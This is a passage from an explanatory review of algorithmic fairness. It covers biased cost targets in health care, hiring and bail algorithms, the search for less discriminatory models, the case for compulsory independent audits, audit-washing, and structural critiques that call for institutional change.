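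The score, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' own biases all reduce the care that Black patients receive. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked its calibration against the company's chosen target would have passed it.

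Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
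| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. However, this group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored records, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received help.

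The study also undercuts the idea that human review will catch such errors. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

The study by Obermeyer and colleagues is weaker evidence for toolkits. They kept the training method and most of the data, and they write that the correction required no new statistical technique. Someone had to know enough about medicine and insurance to doubt that cost was the right target. A developer who used a toolkit to equalise the errors in predicted cost across groups would have found almost nothing to correct.

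### Experiments in hiring

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested an algorithm in real hiring at a large company. The company had trained a model on its past decisions to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. For a random selection of applicants, the model overrode the choices of experienced recruiters. Candidates only the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those both the model and the recruiters selected. The interviewers did not know whether the model or the recruiters had selected a candidate. The model also brought in more women, more members of racial minorities and more graduates of less prestigious colleges, and the candidates it added were more productive once hired.

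Cowgill argues that a model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the recruiters who made them, because recruiters are inconsistent. Recruiters who usually reject a certain kind of applicant sometimes let one through because of their mood or the weather, and the data then include how such applicants perform.

A hypothetical example based on the assumptions of Cowgill's theoretical model shows when an algorithm trained on a biased recruiter's decisions can avoid copying the bias. Suppose that graduates of little-known colleges would pass the interview 60% of the time and graduates of famous ones 40% of the time. A recruiter who favours famous colleges repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview, one from each kind of college. The company trains a model on records of who got an offer, which don't include who got an interview. If the recruiter picks the little-known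 college in 45 of 100 pairs, the records will contain about 27 offers to its graduates (0.6 × 45) and 22 to the others (0.4 × 55), so the model will learn to favour the better candidates. If the recruiter picks it in only 20 pairs, the records will contain 12 offers to its graduates and 32 to the others, and the model will reproduce the recruiter's bias.

A consistently biased company would therefore gain little from training a model on its own records. Cowgill expects this approach to reduce bias in most cases rather than eliminate it. He also found that a model's internal weights are a poor guide to its effects. An auditor who looks only at the model would miss that it may penalise inexperienced applicants and still help them, if recruiters used to penalise them more.

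More recently, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of applicants from underrepresented minorities, most of them Black or Hispanic, was over 7 points higher. A more diverse shortlist does not by itself show that the AI judged people more fairly, but its scores were also generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' careers a year later. However, other employers' biases may also have shaped those careers.

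The same experiment shows how a gain in scoring can be lost at another stage of hiring. Employers often pair such tools with one-way interviews, in which applicants record their answers with no interviewer present. Applicants invited to a one-way interview were about 53% less likely to continue with their application than those who faced no interview. Those invited to a live online interview were 20% less likely to continue. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the one-way version. An audit of the scores alone would not include the women who had already dropped out.

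The type of algorithm also matters. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2021) used a large firm's recruiting data to compare two designs. A standard model, which favours people like those who have succeeded before, would have chosen far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters did. A model that also raised the scores of applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so that the firm would learn about people it rarely interviewed, improved the quality and diversity of those selected.

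### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity without finding a flaw as specific as the cost target. Models with similar overall accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. One credit model might rely on the length of an applicant's credit history and another on rent payments. If the two predict repayment equally well but young or minority applicants have shorter histories, the second model will approve more of them. A developer can train many such models and choose the one with the smallest disparity. US law gives companies a reason to do this, since a practice that serves a real business need may still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve it as well.

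For example, suppose a lender trains three models and tests them on 2,000 past borrowers, half of them White and half Black:

| Model | Correct predictions | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,700 (85.0%) | 70% | 49% | 0.70 |
| B | 1,696 (84.8%) | 70% | 57% | 0.81 |
| C | 1,640 (82.0%) | 70% | 63% | 0.90 |

A lender that looked only at accuracy would choose A. Model B makes four more mistakes but approves 80 more Black borrowers, so A is hard to defend once someone has found B. The choice between A and C is less clear, because C makes 60 more mistakes than A and no formula can determine whether it still serves the lender's purpose "about as well".

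In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue that any legal definition of the term has to rely partly on a standard of reasonableness. They also show why developers need fresh data to compare models. A developer who tests hundreds of models on the same 2,000 borrowers will find some that look fair by luck, and those models may not look fair on the next applicants. They identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for a less discriminatory model, but they find these limits weak, so they are a poor excuse for not searching.

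A more basic limit is that the target is fixed before the search begins. In the health-care study, the model that predicted illness was clearly worse at predicting cost, so a search restricted to models that predicted cost equally well would have excluded it.

### Do simulated gains survive in practice?

Much of the evidence for correcting algorithms comes from simulations, the best known of which is about bail. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study in which a model, rather than a judge, chose which New York defendants to jail before trial. By focusing on the highest-risk defendants, the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most.

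Such estimates are limited because nobody knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. Researchers can partly work around this because courts assign many cases more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others. They start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and have the model pick the riskiest to jail, until the release rate matches that of the strict judges. They then compare the resulting crime rate with that of the strict judges. This confirms that models predict risk better than judges do, but it tests only the jailing of additional people. Estimating the effect of releasing people whom judges jailed still requires an assumption about how they would behave.

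Judges can also ignore the model. In November 2019, New York introduced a release tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centre had helped build. The old tool recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of White ones. The new one recommended it at nearly equal rates, 83.9% and 83.5%, but judges released 69.4% of Black defendants and 72.0% of White ones, a gap of 2.6 points. The figures do not include judges' decisions under the old tool, so they cannot be used to measure how much the new one changed actual releases. By contrast, in an earlier hiring experiment by Avery and others, showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap in their own assessments.

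Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that risk tools in criminal justice have mostly disappointed. Many predict no better than judges, and in some places decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years. They blame the way the tools are built, saying that vendors often predict the wrong outcome, ignore the gap in the data or fail to study how judges will respond, and that the agencies that buy the tools cannot spot these mistakes. This explanation is more than a label applied to every tool that fails, because Ludwig and Mullainathan name the mistakes in advance and want tools tested before deployment, as new medicines are. If tools that passed such tests still made no difference, that would count against their account.

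### Who chooses the target?

Critics can also object that the most important corrections are not really technical. The people who run a hospital programme have to decide whether its purpose is to serve the most expensive patients or the sickest. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm followed normal industry practice by predicting cost. It agreed to work on a different target after outsiders showed it the problem, but another company might have refused.

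Kleinberg and colleagues agree that people make these choices, and call them the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms. They think this strengthens the case for using algorithms, because a developer has to write the choice down. A police chief can say that a department wants "good officers" without deciding what that means, but a developer has to specify whether the model should look for recruits who will make many arrests or who will get on with the community. Others can then challenge that decision.

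They also acknowledge that no change to a hiring model can show a company what would happen if it made its workplace less hostile to women. If women perform worse because their colleagues are hostile to them, the model can predict only that they will perform worse. Mullainathan likewise writes that better algorithms will not resolve deep structural bias.

They also do not think that companies will reliably make these corrections if left alone. Kleinberg and colleagues want a legal duty to store an algorithm's training data and other components so that investigators can examine them and run experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked the regulation his argument depends on.

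## The case for independent and compulsory audits

Mullainathan's case for correcting algorithms depends on a regulator that the United States lacked. Advocates of independent and compulsory audits start from the same problem, accepting that auditors can find bias and that developers can often reduce it, but doubting that companies will look hard for it, or publish what they find, unless the law makes them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared thirteen kinds of audit and inspection, from toy safety to nursing homes, and concluded that calling for audits achieves little by itself. They argue that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and decides what happens afterwards.

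The argument for compulsion is mainly about incentives. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people working on or around AI audits and interviewed ten others in depth. Several interviewees said that companies prefer not to know whether their systems discriminate, because an audit that finds bias also creates evidence for a lawsuit. If so, the companies with the worst systems have the least reason to volunteer. Of those surveyed, 95% wanted the law to require audits, though they disagreed on whether the requirement should cover all AI systems or only high-stakes ones. The respondents were hardly neutral, since auditors would gain business from such a law and most of the others were researchers or advocates.

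### Seven conditions and the evidence for them

Between them, the two papers set out seven conditions for an audit that makes a difference:

| Condition | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Independence from the audited company | The auditor goes easy on a client to keep its business |
| Legal access to data and model | The company chooses what the auditor sees |
| A fixed standard | The company picks a test it can pass |
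| Publication | The company hides or misdescribes a bad result |
| Accredited auditors | Incompetent or compliant firms sell cheap approval |
| A route for people harmed | The auditor misses problems that the company never thought of |
| Penalties | The company ignores the findings |

The evidence is strongest for independence, and it comes from other industries. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. The benefits of forcing companies to change auditors regularly have been less clear, because a new auditor has to learn the business.

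All thirteen schemes give the auditor access to confidential information, which AI auditors often lack. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of hired auditors and half of outside auditors said they could not get the data or technical access they needed, while no in-house auditor reported this problem. Companies often cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. NIST, the US government's standards institute, addresses that objection in its face recognition tests by having companies run their software through a special interface, so they don't have to hand over the model.

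Outsiders who collect their own data take a legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, may make it a crime to gather data from a website against its terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Ojewale and colleagues recount that the company implied a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, and backed down when the commission said that was inaccurate.

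There is a good case for a fixed audit standard. In one study, food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a later trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. AI auditors have even less to go on, since only 7% of those surveyed used a standardised framework and tools. But very detailed rules can turn an audit into box-ticking. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audits algorithms, feared that the law would define an audit too narrowly, and respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define one at all.

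Auditors rarely publish their results. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four supplied any results, and several blamed confidentiality agreements. O'Neil said that clients would not hire her if she insisted on disclosure. A legal duty to publish would remove that problem, since no client could demand secrecy from any auditor. The evidence that publicity changes behaviour is mixed. One study found that food businesses followed the rules more closely when inspection results were public, but other studies found no effect, and some restaurant grading schemes suffered from grade inflation.

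Accreditation has the weakest support. Almost half of the survey's respondents ranked it last among thirteen possible regulations. It could also shut out journalists and community groups, who have exposed many of the best-known cases. Studies of accountants found that the strictness of licensing made no meaningful difference to their quality. Raji and colleagues still favour accreditation by a professional body over state licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors and demand for them is likely to grow.

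Auditors can use complaints to decide where to look. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. However, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about problems in the street, so an auditor who relied on complaints could overlook the people a bias audit should protect. People also cannot complain about an algorithm they have never heard of, which is why respondents ranked a duty to notify those affected second only to compulsory audits.

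Of the auditors surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said they lacked a commitment from companies to fix the problems an audit found. These figures don't show how many of the recommendations were good, but they do show that auditors can do little to make companies act without outside pressure, such as penalties.

### Which audits led to change

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked for the consequences of past audits. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples from journalism, campaign groups, law firms, government and consultancies. Raji also co-authored this study and the one on audit tools by Ojewale and colleagues, so the agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

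Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped to stop the use of a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. They also contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using one of its audience-selection tools for housing adverts. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order stopping Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped to end the use of a visa-sorting algorithm and the one that graded school-leavers' exams in 2020.

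The results of audits by paid consultancies and by academics were mostly unclear. Academic audits rarely came with a demand for any particular change, although a few, such as *Gender Shades*, were very influential.

This does not measure success rates, because Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations as their examples outside academia, and the failures of journalists and campaigners attract less notice than their successes. Consultants' work is also confidential, so some of it may have led to changes that nobody outside the company knows about.

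Even so, the findings are in tension with part of the case for compulsory audits. The journalists had no legal right of access, accreditation or official standard, but they were independent, published everything and named a specific company or agency. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the choice of target, the scope and how the auditor communicates the results.

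Advocates of compulsory audits reasonably answer that much of the pressure came from legal authority. A court ordered Idaho to stop, and the Justice Department had the power to make Facebook settle. Investigations by outsiders also depend on luck, as The Markup's did with PredPol. Journalists may be good at exposing one bad system, but they cannot check every lender and employer each year.

### What audit software does not provide

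If the obstacles are access and enforcement, better fairness toolkits will not remove them. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools. At least 184 helped auditors set or manage standards, and at least 116 helped them analyse a system's performance. About a dozen gave auditors structured access to a company's data or models, about as many supported campaigns for change, and only two were for communicating results. Ojewale and colleagues found no public register of audit reports.

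In interviews, auditors described the same imbalance. One from a campaign group wished for "something to force people to give me their data". Companies had built three-quarters of the tools for structured access and often required auditors to explain beforehand what they intended to test, which gives a company time to prepare. Auditors who collected data themselves had to write programs that kept breaking when websites changed. A government auditor with access to the data said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant.

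One journalist thought inside access could mislead investigators, because the company decides what they see, and preferred to study the decisions that affect people. This argument is fair when the goal is to measure a disparity, but less convincing when the goal is to explain one, because outputs alone often don't reveal the cause.

### The analogy with financial auditing

Most proposals for compulsory audits are based on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's confidential records, checks them against agreed rules, and publishes an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the records. The approach is attractive for AI because an auditor could test a company's claims without making its model public.

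The first difficulty is that bias auditing has no equivalent of the accounting rules. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and under 5% of the documents referred to an established standard. About two-thirds of these audits were proposals or concepts, so the figure reflects research more than practice. A standard would also be harder to write for bias than for accounts, because fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ, and whoever chose a metric would also be choosing which group bears more of the errors. Raji and colleagues suggest starting with existing law. An auditor could ask whether an advertising system breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased.

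An audit against a clear standard can still miss discrimination. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, imagine an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female ones. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but something has kept women from applying. They propose also comparing applicants with the wider population. Galdon Clavell and Aumaitre work for Eticas, which sells audits of this broader kind, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

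The second difficulty is that financial auditing has never solved the problem of who pays. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the collapse of the American energy company Enron in 2001 showed the danger. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. Raji and colleagues note that many people blame this relationship for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. The law already required audits, accountants already needed licences, and the accounts were public, which suggests that these conditions are not enough on their own.

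Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. One study found that the board's inspections improved the quality of audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for the companies that build the most advanced AI, and ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the client. The proposal concerns safety and security, but the reasoning applies equally to bias. The paper also points out that accounts describe a year that is already over, while a company can change an AI system at any time, so a favourable audit may be out of date within weeks.

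The AI audit market already looks somewhat like accounting before Enron. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. Large consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture offer AI audits alongside their other services. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found that financial auditors tended to produce worse audits when they expected to sell the client other services later, though another found no such effect on expert reports for takeover targets.

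*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces algorithm audits to older experiments on discrimination in housing and employment, in which researchers often worked with the communities affected. The matched-résumé studies belong to this tradition. Auditors who work this way do not need the company's permission or money. Their method is much better at catching unequal treatment than at certifying that a system is fair, which may be why companies prefer audits modelled on accounting.

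### Audit-washing

Some critics think even a well-run audit can do harm by making a system that nobody should use look respectable. Sloane argues in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that because "algorithmic audit" has no clear definition, audits can become "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimise products based on pseudoscience. An auditor could confirm, for instance, that software sold as a way to read a job applicant's character from their face gives men and women equal scores. The software would still be worthless, but its maker could advertise it as audited.

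Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, used a method it attributed to the ACLU to claim that it was "100% accurate" across all demographic groups. The claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had obtained people's photographs.

Pymetrics funded an audit of its own system and helped frame the questions, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting study. When the company marketed this as a third-party audit, members of the conference that had published the study objected in an open letter. The audit covered the company's code and safeguards, but not the real applicants among whom Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact. An employer who saw only the word "audited" could easily have missed that distinction.

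A standard can make audit-washing easier. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that a poorly designed standard lends credibility to audits that meet its wording but not its creators' aims. This complicates the case for compulsory audits, because a fixed standard is one of the conditions their advocates set.

The best reply from supporters of audits is that without them much of the harm would stay invisible. NIST had tested face recognition for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after *Gender Shades* was published. It then found that some groups were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. Audits can also help to get rid of a system, not just certify it. The campaigns against the British visa algorithm and the Idaho cuts relied on close examination of how those systems worked, and they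 ended in withdrawal or a court order.

Sloane's objection therefore applies much more strongly to audits that a company commissions than to those by outsiders, who can ask whether a product works at all and whether anyone should use it. But even outsiders cannot measure everything. Birhane and colleagues give the example of surveillance that makes people afraid to speak or gather. They think opposing it requires arguments about rights, which no audit can replace.

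Making audits compulsory could also make audit-washing worse. Once a company must pass an audit to operate, a lenient auditor becomes more valuable to it, as with the car inspectors. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may depend on one another and that they reviewed the evidence for each one separately. A law that required audits but let companies choose the auditor and ignore the result might be worse than no law. New York City's rules on hiring software are an early test of this possibility.

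## The case that only institutional change will do

An auditor can establish whether face recognition software makes more mistakes about Black women than about White men, but that result does not settle whether the police should use the software. Structural critics think the decision to use a system often matters more than its error rates. They argue that metrics, toolkits and audits leave that decision with the same companies and agencies, even when the audit is independent and legally required.

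These critics want institutional change rather than a better model. They give several reasons, and a reader can accept some without the others. For instance, someone who thinks companies have too much control over auditing may still find fairness metrics useful.

### Does work on bias crowd out other questions?

Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argue that researchers have seized on versions of fairness that they can express in mathematics, and that this has also narrowed what ethicists, lawyers and journalists think about. Powles and Nissenbaum regard bias as a social problem, so they think a purely computational fix will hide its causes.

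Powles and Nissenbaum argue that even a successful fix can backfire. If face recognition works poorly on women of colour because the training data include too few of them, designers can balance the data, but Powles and Nissenbaum object that this merely enlists designers in improving the system. The correction helps a woman whom the police would have wrongly matched to a suspect, but it also makes it easier for the police to track women of colour at a protest. They would first ask whether to build such a system at all, and who decides. They also want accountability bodies outside the companies, and a way to stop the use of any system that does society too much harm.

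A bias test can clearly leave these questions open, but it is harder to establish that work on bias crowds them out. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, shares much of the critique but concedes that nobody can easily test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. He notes that hiring vendors won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products worked. But Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, point out that research and campaigning after *Gender Shades* led some governments to limit or ban face recognition. In that case, measuring bias helped to raise the question of whether to use the technology.

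### What fairness formulas leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to a habit that programmers learn early. Abstraction means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. It makes code easy to reuse, but Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole hiring process or court system, so a test of the model alone can miss it. They describe five traps, illustrated here with examples from hiring and policing:

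| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Testing the model without the people who act on its output | Recruiters turn down more of the women whom a balanced model recommends |
| Portability | Reusing a method in a setting it does not suit | A developer applies a fairness rule meant for job tests to a patrol map |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | An employer assumes that an impact ratio of 0.85 makes a test lawful |
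| Ripple effect | Ignoring how software changes the people around it | Officers come to expect trouble wherever the map shows a box |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technical | A company buys screening software when its real problem is that women keep quitting |

A pretrial tool can illustrate the framing trap. Suppose it recommends release for 80% of Black defendants and 80% of White defendants. A judge follows all its recommendations, except for rejecting one in ten recommendations to release a Black defendant. Then 80% of White defendants are released but only 72% of Black defendants, although an audit of the tool would find no gap. New York's judges also departed from nearly equal recommendations in a way that favored White defendants, though by much less.

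Formalism matters because the law often depends on reasons as well as results. It is illegal to fire someone because of race but legal to fire the same person for stealing, though the outcome is identical. The right metric also varies with the setting. If a CV screen wrongly rejects a good candidate, that person loses their chance at the job, whereas if it wrongly passes a weak one, the employer conducts an unnecessary interview. In a bail decision, the error to worry about is keeping a harmless person in jail.

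These mistakes can occur before anyone writes code. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* finds them in a tender for a recommender system for public employment services, and an audit of the finished model would not cover the tender stage.

Supporters of technical correction can accept most of this. Ludwig and Mullainathan, for example, also criticise vendors who fail to study how judges will respond to a score. Selbst and colleagues have worked on fair machine learning and want to reform it by bringing people and institutions into the design. Only their solutionism trap suggests that some developers should stop.

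### Is the decision justified at all?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the organisation that makes the decision. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, the county would still have been jailing people before trial for what they might do, which some legal scholars consider unjust whatever the defendant's race. A fairness metric compares defendants with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them should be in jail.

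Narayanan cites Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can identify people who are that dangerous. Narayanan acknowledges that other methods might give a different answer. But if Stevenson and Mayson are right, the well-known bail simulation, in which a model chose whom to jail more accurately than judges did, was improving a policy that should not exist.

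Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, considers a risk score that never makes a mistake and so satisfies both ProPublica's metric and Northpointe's. Yet at the reoffending rates in ProPublica's data, a court that jailed everyone the score flagged would jail Black defendants about 1.3 times as often as White ones. Green attributes the higher risk to past and present discrimination, so the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that injustice created. A defender of the score could reply that the court would jail only people who were going to reoffend, and that their victims matter too.

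Green also draws on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argued in 2019 that work on algorithmic fairness repeats the weaknesses of antidiscrimination law by looking for bad actors, treating each kind of disadvantage separately and considering only a limited set of goods. Developers can partly fix the second weakness, since toolkits such as Fairlearn can compare results across combinations of race and sex.

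In hiring, the equivalent question is whether a test measures anything useful. Narayanan knew of no vendor that had let outsiders check whether its product predicted job performance. He describes an experiment by Bavarian Broadcasting with Retorio, which scores video interviews. The same video got a much higher score when the reporters digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Even if such tools treated groups equally, they would still make applicants perform for a machine to no purpose, and Narayanan calls fixing their bias "a bandage for a bandage". Employers mostly use them for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, a pattern that no metric comparing applicants for a single job will reveal.

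Newer evidence is more favorable to some hiring tools. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, a commercial tool predicted applicants' later careers better than recruiters did. The experiment covered only one tool, but it shows that outsiders can test validity, and an audit that did so would answer much of Narayanan's objection. US law requires evidence of validity only when a test has an adverse impact, so an employer whose test is equally useless for every group does not have to show that it works.

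### How a fair system can deepen inequality

Kasy and Abebe (2020) show in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that a decision can become fairer by a standard definition while making people less equal. Many definitions require equal treatment for people of equal "merit", where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants more of. If an employer cared only about profit and could predict every applicant's productivity perfectly, its hiring would satisfy predictive parity by definition, however unequal the result.

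Suppose an employer considers 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 in the first and 80 in the second would be productive. It cannot tell which ones, but it hires all 200 because the average worker in each group is still worth the wage. Of those hired, 60% of the first group and 80% of the second turn out to be productive, which violates predictive parity. Then the employer acquires a perfect test and keeps only the productive workers. The policy now satisfies predictive parity, because everyone still employed from either group is productive. But 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second have lost their jobs, so the two groups' employment rates, which were equal, now differ by 20 percentage points.

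Kasy and Abebe add that a fairness definition covers only one decision. If one group was already poorer, a subsidy for hiring its members could reduce inequality in society and still violate predictive parity. Comparing group averages can also hide large inequalities within each group.

They tested the idea on the COMPAS data by estimating how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores. The first lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every White defendant's by one. The second used the actual scores, and the third used perfect ones. The last column gives the difference in jail time between defendants at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

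| Scores | Flagged people who reoffended (Black / White) | Average days in jail (Black / White) | Racial gap in days | Spread in days, all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

The adjusted scores do worst on predictive parity but have about half the racial gap in jail time. Perfect scores satisfy predictive parity, yet the racial gap is almost the same as under the actual scores and the spread among defendants more than doubles. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that scores vary as if at random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They also leave out any crimes that better scores might prevent, so they do not show which scores would be best overall.

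Kasy and Abebe also want to know who gets to choose what the algorithm maximises. They suggest working backwards from an organisation's decisions to the weight it gives each person's interests. If it is acting consistently, it helps someone only when:

weight × benefit to the person > cost

Suppose a programme costs $1,000 a place, and an agency admits an applicant to whom it would be worth $500 but rejects one to whom it would be worth $2,000. That choice makes sense only if the agency gives the first applicant a weight above 2 and the second a weight below 0.5, so that it values a dollar for the first at more than four times a dollar for the second. An auditor could estimate such weights, and Kasy and Abebe provide a guide to auditing an algorithm's effect on inequality. Their argument is a reason to measure more than fairness metrics do, and doesn't support abandoning measurement.

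### Who controls the audits and the toolkits

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that the technology industry has captured the field. Its *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) describes audits as procedures that a company can absorb as a cost of doing business, unlike a rule that forbids a practice. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a congressional hearing that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have released their own auditing tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo audits, but it defines the risks so broadly that the consultancy Deloitte proposed using its own methods.

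According to the AI Now Institute, the work of finding harm falls to researchers and communities with little money. Inviting affected people to take part in audits may only add to their burden if they gain no control over the result.

A company might back a rule that was both cheap and effective, so industry support does not prove that audits are useless. The AI Now Institute sees more promise in investigations of whether a company has broken a specific rule, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms. Raji and colleagues similarly propose auditing advertising systems against particular provisions of housing law.

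Fairness toolkits raise the issue of power inside companies. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined the work users were expected to do with 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Some toolkits, including Fairlearn, described fairness as "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as software, but most offered mainly technical help for individual developers and data scientists. Many advised consulting the people a system affects but gave little guidance on how to find them or what influence they should have.

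The toolkits offered even less to a developer who finds a problem and meets resistance from a manager. In a set of cards, the design company IDEO told teams that any member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag", but a flag achieves little if managers can ignore it or dismiss the person who objects, as Google did with Timnit Gebru. Another guide advised executives to settle stalemates. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources for workplace organising, and one other gave community groups questions to put to officials and vendors.

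Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety and studied documents rather than people at work. Their study therefore shows what these toolkits omit, but not whether adding what is missing would change a company's decisions. They would keep toolkits, but recommend designing them to help employees act together.

### What institutional change would involve

The simplest institutional change would be for a county to stop using a risk score to decide whom to jail before trial, or never to buy one, just as some cities have banned police face recognition. A less drastic change would be to give other people a veto, for example by requiring public defenders and a residents' board to consent before the county buys or renews the software. For the companies that build such systems, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) called for rank-and-file employees to be represented in internal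 governance.

The county could also give defendants the right to see the data behind a score, correct mistakes and have a person reconsider the decision. Narayanan considers the lack of such rights a main cause of harm, especially where governments have used software to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system brought down the government in 2021. Agencies resist appeals because handling them requires paid staff, which reduces the savings from automation. Vendors often promise full automation and then, when errors are found, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

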